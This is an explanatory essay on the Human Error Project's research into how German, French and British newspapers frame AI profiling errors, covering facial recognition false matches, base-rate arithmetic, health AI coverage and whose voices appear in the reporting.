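# Veronica Barassi and the Human Error Project on how European news media frame AI errors

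## What is the Human Error Project, and what does it count as an AI error?

The Human Error Project is a research programme at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland that studies how European societies make sense of the mistakes AI systems make about people. Veronica Barassi, an anthropologist and professor of media and communication studies, launched it there in 2020. It focuses on algorithmic profiling, the use of data and software to infer what a person is like or will do, often to make a decision about them. Banks and insurers do this when they score applicants, as do immigration officials when they use software to help decide asylum claims. The project also covers technologies that recognise faces, voices and emotions.

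Barassi came to the topic through an ethnographic study, carried out between 2016 and 2019, of how children are profiled from before birth. In May 2020 she sent the European Commission a paper titled *The Human Error in AI and Children's Rights*. Four researchers joined her for the new project. Antje Scharenberg studies how profiling affects human agency, and Philip Di Salvo studies journalists who cover AI errors. Marie Poux-Berthe is writing a doctorate on old age and digital technology, and Rahi Patra is writing one on surveillance. Patra's subject is surveillance in health according to the project's website, but surveillance of Dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste order, according to a later post by Barassi for the London School of Economics' media blog. The University of St. Gallen's Basic Research Fund pays for Barassi's part, a two-year study of conflicts over profiling,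 according to the university's research entry, *The Human Error Project*.

The team studies three fields: the news media, civil society organisations (non-governmental groups that act for affected people or the public) and technology businesses, particularly what the Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions* calls "critical tech entrepreneurs". It planned 100 in-depth interviews, a mapping of organisations, and critical discourse analysis, a qualitative method of reading texts closely for the assumptions and power relations they carry. For the first report, in December 2022, the team applied that method to 520 newspaper articles. Such an analysis largely involves looking for news frames, the ways reports select and arrange facts to suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. For example, a story about a false face match can open with the engineers who plan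 to add more photographs to the training data, or with the woman the police stopped. Both versions may contain the same facts, but they lead the reader to blame different people.

### Bias, inaccuracy and unaccountability

"The human error of AI" is the team's umbrella term for what goes wrong when software profiles people. The term reverses a selling point of profiling. Institutions adopt profiling partly to avoid human error, but the project argues that human assumptions, data and institutions reintroduce it. The term has three parts.

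Bias, in the project's sense, arises because people make AI systems and their values and beliefs shape the result. In *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* (2021), Aradau and Blanke recount a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which commercial facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with people who had been arrested. The false matches disproportionately affected people of colour, including six members of the Congressional Black Caucus. Each match was a wrong output that anyone could have caught by checking one name, but detecting the bias requires looking at the pattern across all 28.

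According to the project, inaccuracy starts in the data. People leave messy, contradictory traces in everyday life, and software processes them outside the context that gave them meaning. Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops?*, their introduction to a collection of essays on errors in social and technical systems, mention an AI system that misidentified a crime reporter as a criminal. He had written about trials, so his name presumably appeared alongside other people's crimes throughout the data. This could happen even if all his articles were accurate. Deleting the false statement would correct the output without removing the cause of the error.

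Unaccountability means that nobody can explain or verify a prediction, so the person concerned cannot challenge it. This can happen without a wrong output. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued the South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition. The High Court in Cardiff sided with the police, partly because an officer checks each match. In 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment on error and discrimination. Aradau and Blanke report that it did so because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through anyone independent, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

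### What 97% accuracy leaves out

Even a system with 97% accuracy leaves a 3% margin of error, as Patra writes in *Reporting AI Errors?*, and those errors can have dire effects when the software is profiling people. The severity of those effects depends a good deal on how rare the software's target is. The following example uses invented numbers that do not come from the project.

Suppose the police use the software to screen 100,000 people, of whom 100 are on a wanted list. It flags 97% of the people on the list and clears 97% of everyone else. That means it flags 97 wanted people and misses 3. Of the other 99,900 people, it clears 96,903 and wrongly flags 2,997. It classifies 97,000 people correctly, so the advertised 97% accuracy is correct, but nearly all of those people are not on the list. Only 97 of the 3,094 flags the officers receive, about 3%, are right.

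If *p* is the share of the crowd on the list, *s* the share of those people the software flags, and *c* the share of everyone else it clears, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). About a quarter of the same software's flags would be correct if one person in a hundred were on the list, and 97% would be if half the crowd were. If only one in a thousand were on the list, the software would have to clear about 99.9% of everyone else for even half its flags to be correct.

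In 2018, the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported a similar real figure, saying that police facial recognition was wrong nine times out of ten. That figure is old. Aradau's *Error* (2025) cites the US standards institute NIST as reporting that accuracy has improved markedly, though error rates are higher where good photographs are hard to get. The 97% is not an estimate of how current systems perform.

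All 2,997 false flags also count equally in this arithmetic, whoever receives them. Suppose one minority makes up a tenth of the crowd and receives half of the false flags. The software would then flag about 15% of the unlisted people in that group and 1.7% of the unlisted people outside it, but the headline accuracy would still be 97%. The numbers also don't show what happens after a flag, which might be a second glance from an officer or an arrest, or whether the person ever learns of it and can object. They don't measure whether the right people are on the watchlist either. An academic evaluation of the London police's trials found high error rates and ambiguity about who belonged on the list.

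### The political life of error

Somebody has to choose which errors a system makes, and engineers treat that choice as a setting. As Aradau and Blanke explain, a police force can have a system that catches every suspect but also catches many innocent people, or one that spares the innocent but misses some suspects.

In machine learning, "error" has a technical meaning quite unlike the project's. It is the measured distance between a model's output and the data, and training consists of reducing that distance. *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (2026), published in the Journal for the History of Knowledge, points out that every text ChatGPT produces results from this kind of gradual correction. Aradau and Blanke contrast this with the approach of Alphonse Bertillon, a nineteenth-century French police official who identified suspects by measuring their bodies and tried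 to tame measurement errors by keeping them within fixed bounds. Machine learning, they argue, optimises error instead: any error that remains is a reason to collect more data and adjust the model again.

This is awkward for critics, because developers can use their complaints about error to improve the next version. When researchers and campaigners showed that facial recognition did badly on darker-skinned faces, developers gathered face images in Africa and Asia on a large scale. Aradau and Blanke use "the political life of error" to describe how such arguments move between laboratories, courts and public debate, gaining force in one place and losing it in another.

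The Human Error Project counts itself among the scholars who want that life studied. Its central question, what people do once they find out that AI systems misread them, draws heavily on Aradau and Blanke. They avoid definitions and taxonomies of error, and in a later essay Aradau recommends asking "how is error?" instead of "what is error?". The project departs from them in this one respect, by beginning with a three-part definition.

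### Barassi's theory of AI errors

In *Toward a theory of AI errors*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Barassi (2024) sets out to give the definition a theoretical basis. She writes that computer scientists understand AI failure as something they can predict and learn from, while she regards it as a "complex social reality" in which data, technical design and structural inequality interact, companies turn the products into commodities, and people fight over the results. She argues that such failures derive from errors in how a system produces knowledge. The system mischaracterises people because it rests on what she calls flawed cognitive relations, and the visible failure follows.

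In her post for the London School of Economics, Barassi follows Kate Crawford in observing that training data sorts the "human body" into male and female, adult and young, and that such categories are cultural and political before any software uses them. Her counter-example comes from anthropology. Marilyn Strathern described the Melanesian "dividual", a person who is made up of relations with others and has no sharp boundary. A dataset with one row per individual excludes this view of the person because it treats each person as a separate unit. Barassi calls this narrowing human reductionism.

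The philosophical part draws on theories of error, and Patra singles out Indian philosophy. Classical Indian schools debated for centuries how someone can mistake a rope for a snake in bad light. Some held that the observer projects a real snake, remembered from elsewhere, onto the rope. Others held that the observer fails to distinguish seeing from remembering. On either view, the mistake lies in the relation between the observer and the object, which seems close to what Barassi means by a flawed cognitive relation. Something similar happens in profiling when software applies a pattern extracted from earlier applicants to a new one.

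The team also criticises other research on AI failure. Patra, citing work from 2016 to 2018, writes that AI safety research has too little theory of failure, and that critical scholars such as Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Meredith Broussard use the word "glitches" to expose bias and inequality but never engage with a theory of error. This criticism is partly right. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites research showing that nobody has yet empirically validated a coherent explanation of hallucinations, the false or unverifiable statements that language models produce. But there are many theories of failure in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on decades of research into disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and argues that this work already holds clear lessons for AI about how whole systems of people and machines go wrong. Barassi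 contributes something narrower that was missing, an account of what it is for a machine to get a person wrong.

### How far the definition stretches

The breadth of this concept of error causes problems with systems that work. Big Brother Watch told the British Parliament that live facial recognition would remain too great a risk to civil liberties even if it became more accurate. If the police logged everyone at a demonstration using a system that had negligible error rates, equal across groups, and that independent auditors had examined, the system would not be biased, inaccurate or unaccountable in the ordinary senses of those words. The objection would still apply, because it concerns the power the police would have.

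The project could answer that the decision to watch demonstrators expresses the values of the people who built and bought the system, which fits its definition of bias. By that definition, though, everything people make is biased, and calling something an error no longer helps anyone decide whether to repair a system or stop using it. "Error" can also be too mild a word. Ananny and Hudson introduce an essay by Eugene Jang on healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain, and they note that some of their contributors would call this a loophole. A company that profits from wrongly refusing treatment has little reason to object if critics call the refusals mistakes.

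There is a good argument for a broad definition of error. The biometrics industry counts false accepts, false rejects and a few similar technical failures. Shoshana Magnet, a surveillance scholar whom Aradau discusses, objected that this leaves out how the systems fail along lines of race, class, gender, sexuality and disability. If the project had adopted a narrow definition, it would have let engineers decide what the newspapers it studied could be right or wrong about. A broad definition makes sense for collecting material on a public debate, but deciding what to do about a particular system requires a second step that separates malfunction from misuse. One alternative is to start from harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, does this using a database of more than 1,200 recorded incidents and near misses. Under that approach, an accurate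 system that injures people counts without anyone having to call it mistaken.

The project's boldest claim covers all profiling systems. On its website, the project describes AI systems as "often (if not always) somehow fallacious in reading humans". In a conference abstract, Barassi and Patra drop the hedge and argue that bias, inaccuracy and unaccountability together imply that the systems will *always* be fallacious. Those premises don't support "always". Values shape a census too, but its count of households can still be right. A prediction that nobody can explain may be true. Messy data makes some predictions wrong, but the project describes the data as "often" messy, which supports "often" in the conclusion. The computer scientist Anil Jain made a weaker claim as an expert in the Bridges case, that to his knowledge no facial recognition system is without some error rate. That claim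 holds, but it doesn't imply that a system errs about every person, and the system in the example above was right about 97,000.

"Always" might instead mean that no profile captures a whole person. That is true, but it is equally true of a doctor's notes or a reference letter. Incompleteness becomes an error when an employer or a police force treats the score as a deeper understanding of someone than it is, which Barassi thinks many now do, and then the mistake is at least as much the user's as the software's. Her claim is stronger where there is no settled fact to check the software's output against. Whether a face in a crowd belongs to the person on a list has a definite answer, but it is much less clear what would count as correctly inferring an emotion from a photograph. Ananny and Hudson cite research by Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli which found that emotion detection from still images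 breaks down into inconsistent results in everyday life. "Always" may be nearly right for inferences like that, but the evidence comes from studies of emotion recognition and does not extend to matching faces.

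## How did European newspapers frame AI errors?

For its first report, the Human Error Project used keyword searches to collect 520 articles about AI errors from 15 general-interest newspapers, five each in Germany, France and the UK. The team chose dailies and weeklies from across the political spectrum in each country. In *AI Errors?*, her announcement of the report, Barassi explains that the team chose these countries because they are Europe's biggest economies and leaders in AI, and because the researchers read all three languages. For context, the team also looked at articles from the United States, Switzerland and other countries.

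In critical discourse analysis, small choices of wording matter. "The algorithm rejected her" and "the bank rejected her" can describe the same event, but only the second names someone who could be held responsible. Patra writes that the team saw newspapers as a place where people argue over what technology means, rather than as imposing meanings on readers from above.

In her announcement, Barassi says the project's articles date from February 2020 to February 2022, but in their conference abstract, she and Patra give a start date of September 2020, with the same end date. In her post for the London School of Economics, Barassi calls the work a two-year analysis, which fits the earlier date. A search that began in September would miss most of the coverage of two British stories about AI errors from August 2020. That month, the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges against the South Wales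 Police, and the government dropped an algorithm for setting school-leavers' exam grades after pupils protested.

### Fatalism and misread bodies

In the conference abstract, which appears in the University of St. Gallen's research entry, Barassi and Patra report that the coverage was often fatalistic and resigned, and made technological progress seem inevitable. For example, an article might describe a false face match in detail and still assume that the police will keep using the cameras. They also found that newspapers frequently treated the response to errors as a matter for policy, often without hearing from civil society. These two findings are in some tension, because a journalist who calls for a new law presumably thinks that politicians can still change something. The findings may describe different articles, or articles that present regulation as able only to soften a change that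 nobody can stop.

A majority of the errors in the articles were misreadings of the human body or mind. The first half of the 2022 report covers facial, speech and emotion recognition, where such misreadings are most obvious. The second half covers errors in work, crime and policing, health, and social media censorship. The project's summaries give no figure more precise than "a majority", which describes the errors newspapers reported and doesn't measure how often systems fail. A search that included the words "facial recognition" would naturally find many articles about it. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a wrongful arrest than a rejected loan, since the loan applicant may never learn that software was involved. In *AI bias*, Di Salvo and Scharenberg report that European campaigners see this lack of public awareness as a key problem.

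Coverage also varied by country and political leaning, although the abstract doesn't describe how. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites an earlier study, from 2018, in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. It also cites a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI that found no evidence of strong polarisation, so the divide may depend on which AI story is in the news.

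### Awe, fear and the comparison with humans

The team wrote a second paper based on the same research, about how newspapers sensationalise the boundary between humans and machines. They presented it at a media studies conference in Lyon in July 2023 and then submitted it to a journal. According to Patra's summary, journalists wrote about the power of AI with awe and fear, and repeatedly compared AI errors with human ones. For example, a journalist writing about hiring software might ask whether a biased program is any worse than a biased recruiter.

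Patra sees some value in this comparison. It led journalists to ask whether software can grasp the variety of human experience at all, and to insist on keeping a human in the loop to check the machine's decisions. But journalists who present hiring as a contest between recruiter and program may never ask who chose the hiring criteria or which applicants lose out under both. Patra argues that such coverage "overrode" deeper discussion of structural injustice and human rights.

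That claim is stronger than Patra's other claim, that such discussion was limited. To show that one kind of story displaced another, the team would need to compare newspapers or periods with more and less sensational coverage, and Patra's summary describes no such comparison. Articles about injustice might have been just as scarce without the stories about robots. Di Salvo and Scharenberg go further, writing that the first report showed that "media hype and panic" dominated AI debates. The team collected articles about errors in profiling, so its sample can't show what dominates the debate on AI as a whole.

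### Health and the technical fix

Health coverage is the clearest example of the technical-fix frame, in which better data or models will remove the error. In *AI Errors in Health?*, which draws on the same 520 articles, Barassi and Patra (2022) argue that health software misjudges people partly because it relies on data and measures with a long history of scientific bias. Newspapers rarely made this connection and often took a "techno-solutionist perspective" instead, treating errors as problems for more technology to solve.

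Pulse oximeters, an example not taken from the article, show why the connection matters. These clips estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Software trained on the readings would learn to treat some seriously ill Black patients as healthier than they are. A newspaper might report that the developers plan to add training data from more Black patients, but if nurses measured those patients with the same clips, the new data would contain the same error.

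But a better oximeter would help, and that is also a technical fix. In this example, at least, the frame directs attention to the software when the fault is in the instrument. Barassi and Patra conclude more broadly that societies must learn to coexist with technologies that will always be biased. The oximeter example supports their criticism of the coverage better than it supports that conclusion.

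Other research on health coverage has similar findings, though it measures tone and topics. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes an analysis of 90 newspaper articles, 79 of them British. It classed 78 as positive or hopeful, eight as balanced and four as negative. All 17 articles about clinical prediction were positive. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that coverage of these tools rarely acknowledged ethical, legal and social implications. Both studies looked at coverage of health AI in general, where some optimism is to be expected. Barassi and Patra's finding of faith in technology is more surprising because they started from articles about errors. But their abstract doesn't say how many of the 520 articles concerned health, so it is unclear how much evidence supports "often".

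A related conference paper from the project examined 200 articles about old age in the French mainstream media. It argues that French debate, in the press and at professional events, encourages false expectations of what technology can do for older people. This fits the health finding, but it comes from the same research group.

### Ten false alerts in London

A later British case, from outside the 520 articles, helps show how the technical-fix and rights-harm frames can apply to the same facts. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, published a report on a year of live facial recognition. Its cameras had scanned more than three million faces, and their use had led to 962 arrests. The system had also wrongly flagged ten people, none of whom were arrested. Officers let four pass and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The BBC's *'No arrests from false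 facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten were Black, while the Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras 'more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people'* (2025) describes the eight as "black or ethnic minorities".

A newspaper using the technical-fix frame would probably open with the error rate, which is about 0.0003% for ten false alerts among 3.1 million faces. It would describe the problem as a small remaining defect, name the matching software as the cause, and present a better version as the remedy, with officers checking each alert in the meantime. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) comes close to this, giving the same rate and calling the technology "both effective and accurate".

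The Home Office gave a purer example a little later, in response to tests of a different tool, which police use to search their national photograph database. The Telegraph reports that, at one setting, the tool produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The figure for Black women was 9.9%. The Home Office replied that it had already bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias".

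A newspaper using the rights-harm frame might open with one of the six people officers stopped. The problem would be that innocent people have to account for themselves to the police, and the causes would include decisions about where to send the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. The remedy might be a new law or a halt to deployments. Big Brother Watch (2025) used this frame in its response to the police report, calling the technology "a mass surveillance tool". The group told the BBC it was "disturbing" that 80% of the innocent people wrongly flagged were Black.

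Both versions depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The local news site South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2025 figure makes sense as a share of all alerts, and it is well over a thousand times larger than 0.0003%. It is also far lower than the nine in ten that Big Brother Watch gave in 2018. None of these percentages is false, but a reader who sees only one will get a very different impression of the cameras depending on which one it is.

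The police say that the racial imbalance rests on a very small sample and is not statistically significant. A rough calculation casts some doubt on this. Suppose that 40% of the people scanned were Black, which is the figure the London Assembly gives for Thornton Heath, the highest of the three areas it names. If the system were equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be

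P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(10 − *k*), for *k* = 8, 9, 10,

which comes to about 1.2%. Nearly half the crowd would have to be Black for the chance to reach the conventional threshold of 5%. The police may have used a different test, and the calculation assumes that each false alert is independent, which would not hold if one photograph on the watchlist caused several of them.

Even if the imbalance is real, it could come from who is on the list rather than from software that is worse at reading Black faces. A false alert happens when a passer-by looks like somebody on the list. If Black people are overrepresented there, Black passers-by have more potential lookalikes, and an algorithm that is equally accurate for everyone would still flag more of them by mistake. A new algorithm would then leave much of the imbalance in place. Big Brother Watch's investigations lead made a similar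 point about the technology to South West Londoner, saying "it's how it's used". A journalist who stays within the technical-fix frame has little reason to ask who is on the list.

Coverage mixes the frames. The Telegraph's article opens with bias, quotes police and crime commissioners who complain of inadequate safeguards, and then gives the Home Office's answer about the new algorithm. Two careful readers could disagree about which frame it belongs to. The argument has also continued. In August 2025 the OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025) recorded a Guardian report in which an expert rejected the Metropolitan Police's claim that a study supported its bias-free use of the cameras. The force later won a judicial review of its policy, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts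 in the previous year.

### Counting risks in larger samples

The Human Error Project's summaries give no measure of agreement between people coding the same articles. Researchers who expect readers to disagree often report one, commonly Krippendorff's alpha. Omitting it is normal in critical discourse analysis, which treats interpretation as part of the method, but "often", "rarely" and "a majority" are still claims about quantity. The team also began with a firm view. In the University of St. Gallen podcast episode *Machines That Fail Us #1* (2024), team members argue that AI errors are "not mere technical glitches" but something systemic. A researcher who believes this may find an article about retraining a model evasive where another would find it a fair account of a repair.

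Nguyen (2023), in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, offers a useful comparison because he combined automated counting with close reading. He collected 5,423 articles on AI and big data, published between 2010 and 2021, from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. He used software to search them for words that signal particular risks, and its results agreed with those of two human coders at an alpha of 0.80. Words signalling bias or discrimination appeared in 20.4% of the AI articles. He then studied 400 articles in detail, 100 for each of four types of risk.

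Nguyen's reading is more favorable to journalists than Patra's. Some of the articles he studied blamed bias on developers who did not understand how their systems affected different groups, while others blamed government policy or long-standing discrimination. Articles also connected bias to accountability and regulation, but their depth varied greatly, and many mentioned privacy only in passing. Both accounts may be right about their own material. Only 271 of Nguyen's articles, about 5%, came from The Guardian, so he describes mainly American journalism, much of it from specialist technology outlets, while Barassi's team read general-interest newspapers in Europe.

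Two larger studies appeared in 2025. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and sort the negative impacts described in 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one such impact, 32.9% mentioned legal or rights-related risks. The share was 34.3% in European outlets and 52.1% in left-leaning European ones, but the latter supplied only 2.5% of the European articles.

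The one-third figure is hard to compare directly with Patra's findings, although it seems to show much more attention to rights. The rights category is broad and includes copyright infringement and the use of deepfakes to tamper with evidence. Discrimination and bias appeared in only 13.0% of the articles worldwide. The researchers also counted topics rather than frames, so an article that mentions a biased algorithm and then praises the new version would count as rights-related coverage, even though it uses the technical-fix frame.

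In their six-country study of 31,252 articles, Allaham and colleagues identified 12,385 that described negative impacts of AI. In the UK, 21.2% of these concerned discrimination or toxic content. In the United States, the share was higher in right-leaning outlets (36.1%) than in left-leaning ones (24.9%). The two groups covered different stories under this topic, which may explain why the shares seem to reverse the usual political pattern. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested because of a false face match.

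In the 27-country study, two people sorted 1,060 impacts by hand and agreed closely (alpha of 0.97), but GPT-4o put 14.6% of those impacts in plainly wrong categories. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Both 2025 studies used only articles in English, so they can't be used to check what Barassi's team found in German and French newspapers. For Germany, *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) cites research which found that newspapers focused especially on accountability and transparency when they mentioned the risks of AI. It also describes ethics as a niche topic in AI coverage generally, which agrees with the project's view that critical discussion was limited. However, the cited research suggests that the German press did discuss unaccountability when it covered risks.

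The age of the articles is a more serious limit. The last of the 520 dates from February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, most journalists and readers had never used a system that could write a fluent false answer, and the errors in the news were mostly ones that institutions made about other people. Findings on later coverage are mixed. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes a shift from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen studied coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three leading newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the coverage was more nuanced and critical than people had assumed, despite an evident fascination with ChatGPT.

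Awe and fear still appear in German coverage of AI. In 2026 Der Spiegel put the words "Deadly Intelligence" on its cover above an AI-generated robot head, half human and half metal skull. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, objected that the image both humanises and demonises AI. One cover can't establish a trend, but this one closely matches the blurring of human and machine that Patra described.

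## Whose voices are heard when AI goes wrong?

According to the abstract listed by the University of St. Gallen, the newspapers in the Human Error Project's study often treated the response to AI errors as a policy matter and often left out civil society and grassroots groups. Most campaign groups spend much of their time asking for policy changes. When a newspaper covers policy without them, its readers will hear mainly about the policies that ministers and companies favour.

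Researchers who study public debate call having a voice in the news "standing". Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) explain in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* that people with standing argue for themselves rather than only being discussed by others. Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose claimants for fraud checks, and wrongly stops a mother's payments as a result. The company that sold the software will probably offer to recalibrate it, and the minister may promise a code of practice. The mother wants her money back and wants to know what was in her file. A welfare rights group that has seen forty similar cases may want the office to stop using the software. If a reporter has room for only two of these people, the choice of whom to quote largely determines which remedies readers will consider.

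Real policy debates divide in a similar way. The European Commission held a public consultation before it drafted the EU's AI Act. Civil society favoured strict rules, while technology companies wanted to avoid regulation that might hinder innovation, according to *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026).

### Who gets quoted

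The best-known figures come from a 2018 study by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. It found that 60% of UK news articles on AI started from an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that industry supplied twice as many of the quoted sources as academia. The Constructive Institute, a Danish centre for journalism, cites these figures in its own study. They help explain why the press covers errors differently from products. Companies provide spokespeople and quotations when they launch a product, but banks don't issue press releases when their software wrongly turns customers down.

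Zai and colleagues studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the United States between November 2020 and November 2022, a period that largely overlaps with the project's. Business and scientific figures had high standing, and journalists supplied much of the context. Most positions on progress and the economy were favourable to AI, while ethical arguments were underrepresented. The researchers also compared human coding with automated analysis, and found that the software overestimated the role of politicians because it counted names, including those of politicians who were not quoted. This matters for the finding about policy, because an article can mention several ministers without including their views on what should happen next.

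The Danish study covers AI in health. It draws on a search of Danish newspapers from January 2024 to March 2025 for articles containing both "AI" and a word beginning with the Danish for "health". The search produced 419 results. Removing duplicates, opinion pieces and articles that mentioned the subject only in passing left 26, of which 22 were positive, two neutral and two critical. They quoted 53 sources, including 24 researchers, doctors and AI experts, eight business representatives, eight politicians, six civil servants, five interest organisations (three of them the Danish Cancer Society) and only one patient. The published categories add up to only 52. Nobody quoted was a specialist in data ethics or digital privacy.

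That patient, who had once been in hospital with severe depression, appeared in an article in the weekly Weekendavisen about software that predicts which psychiatric patients will need readmission. The patient feared that doctors would pay attention to the prediction instead of the person in front of them. A more accurate model would not remove that worry, and might make it worse. None of the other 52 sources spoke from that position. The article was one of the two critical ones. The other reported that the municipality of Gribskov had scrapped an AI project because the supplier couldn't get it to work. The same newspaper had earlier reported on the project's promised savings.

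This study is small and left out the opinion pages, where patients' groups may be more likely to appear. Like the other research on health coverage, it wasn't limited to errors, and a journalist reporting on a new scanner may have no injured patient to interview. Business representatives made up only about 15% of the sources, so industry didn't dominate as it did in the British findings. But an expert can have an interest in the tool they praise, since a doctor who helped develop it still counts as an expert. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the Reuters Institute study, told the Danish author that much of the coverage is still "the uncritical, source-driven kind".

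### What the campaigners say

The project's second report, by Scharenberg, Barassi and Di Salvo, is about the groups that the newspapers often left out. According to Scharenberg (2024) in *Civil Society’s Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe*, the first part maps the European organisations that work on digital rights and algorithmic injustice, with their missions and methods, and the second examines how they understand AI errors and what they think can be done about them. The team interviewed activists and representatives of these organisations. Scharenberg and Di Salvo (2024) summarise the answers in *Why AI bias is a systemic rather than a technological problem* but don't give the number of interviews, so it is hard to know how many people "most" refers to in their summary.

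Most of the interviewees thought that AI can often be racist, discriminatory and reductionist in how it interprets people. Many also said that errors are symptoms of social problems that long predate the software. Scharenberg and Di Salvo give the example of predictive policing, which uses past police records to forecast crime. If officers have stopped more people in one district, the records will contain more offences from there, and the software will send officers back. A better algorithm trained on the same records would have the same problem. These campaigners therefore think the remedy has to include changing how the police behave.

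Their view is very close to the research team's own. This may be because both are right, but the team also chose whom to interview, and people who work for digital rights organisations are likely to be critical of profiling. Other civil society groups may want different things, such as a patients' association that campaigns for hospitals to adopt a diagnostic tool sooner. Including more civil society voices in newspapers would therefore not necessarily mean more opposition to AI.

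Some interviewees hesitated to use phrases such as "AI ethics", and some did not say "AI" at all. They preferred "advanced statistics" or "automated decision making". These terms avoid implying that the software has an intelligence it may lack, but a reporter looking for a comment on AI may pass over an organisation that never uses the term, and so may a researcher who selects articles by keyword.

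Scharenberg describes the obstacles as technological, discursive and political. Even people who know that software has judged them often can't find out how it works or who is responsible for an unfair decision. Campaigners also have to explain a particular problem clearly in public while challenging the belief that AI can cure social problems in general. They also face the power of the large technology companies.

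Scharenberg and Di Salvo cite the AI Act as the organisations' main success. Several of the organisations took part in initiatives connected with it, and some directly helped to expose and close loopholes that companies could have used. Scharenberg and Di Salvo write that the wider resistance influenced regulators "in crucial ways", although interviews with campaigners can't establish how much of the final law was due to them. The groups disagree about how far the law can help. Some want an outright ban on facial recognition in public spaces, while others doubt that regulation alone can solve the problems.

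### Coverage of the AI Act

If campaigners had some influence on the law, reporters covering it had reason to call them. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez examined Spanish coverage of the law, starting from 306 items that El País, El Mundo, El Español and El Diario published online between January 2020 and August 2024. They found imbalances in how the newspapers represented digital rights groups and large technology companies. They concluded that the coverage seemed to address politicians, experts and interested organisations more than the ordinary users the law is meant to protect.

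*La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) reports no voices from civil society or from people harmed by AI systems in the Italian newspaper articles it analysed. The study covered 563 articles from the print editions of Corriere della Sera, Il Sole 24 Ore, La Repubblica and Il Giornale, published between 1 May and 15 August 2024, when the AI Act received its final approval and entered into force. The newspapers and their experts repeatedly called for "rules" on AI but showed little sign of knowing that the EU had just adopted some.

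Carrer and Chiusi list several stories from the same months that appeared elsewhere but not in the Italian sample. In one, Amazon workers in Missouri complained that the company's "invasive algorithms" broke labour law. In another, AI had analysed the emotions of British rail passengers without their knowledge.

The Hermes Center, which published the study, is a digital rights group, so it belongs to the part of society whose absence it reports. Its researchers recorded the companies and institutions each article mentioned, which isn't the same as counting who spoke. They also started after the European Parliament passed the law in March 2024, when much of the campaigning was over. A study of Italian news from 2023 might have found more campaigners.

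Neither study covers Germany, France or the UK, so they can't show whether the gap closed in the countries that Barassi's team studied. In Britain, at least, the gap isn't complete. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that speaks for people the police have wrongly stopped, commented on the London police's ten false alerts to both the BBC and a local news site, though hearing from the group is not the same as hearing from one of those people.

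### What journalists say limits them

After studying campaigners and technology entrepreneurs, the project turned to reporters. In *There’s a Struggle over AI and Journalism Is at the Center*, Di Salvo describes interviews with journalists in Europe who work on what he calls the critical AI beat, exposing systems that fail and claims with little basis in reality. He presented preliminary results at a conference in Cardiff in September 2023, but no full paper appears to have followed. The journalists regarded AI errors as "extremely real and significant", and as a sign of social conflicts that they would have to report on later. Di Salvo calls the beat a niche even within technology journalism, so the interviews are a poor guide to how general reporters would handle an AI error, but they do show that some journalists were already looking for such stories.

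Svea Eckert, a freelance technology journalist who works for German public television, is studying more ordinary newsrooms. In *Covering AI*, an interview published in 2026 by the European Science-Media Hub, she describes a year-long fellowship in which she mostly interviews journalists across German newsrooms to find out whether time, expertise, editorial pressure or the structure of the work gets in the way of good reporting on AI. So far she sees a tension between the speed of the news and the time it takes to understand the technology. She says many newsrooms are "struggling or improvising" and the good ones are exceptions. She also says reporters too rarely ask which system is being used, who is using it and who is responsible for it. Her remarks support lack of time and expertise as causes more than editorial pressure, which she is still investigating.

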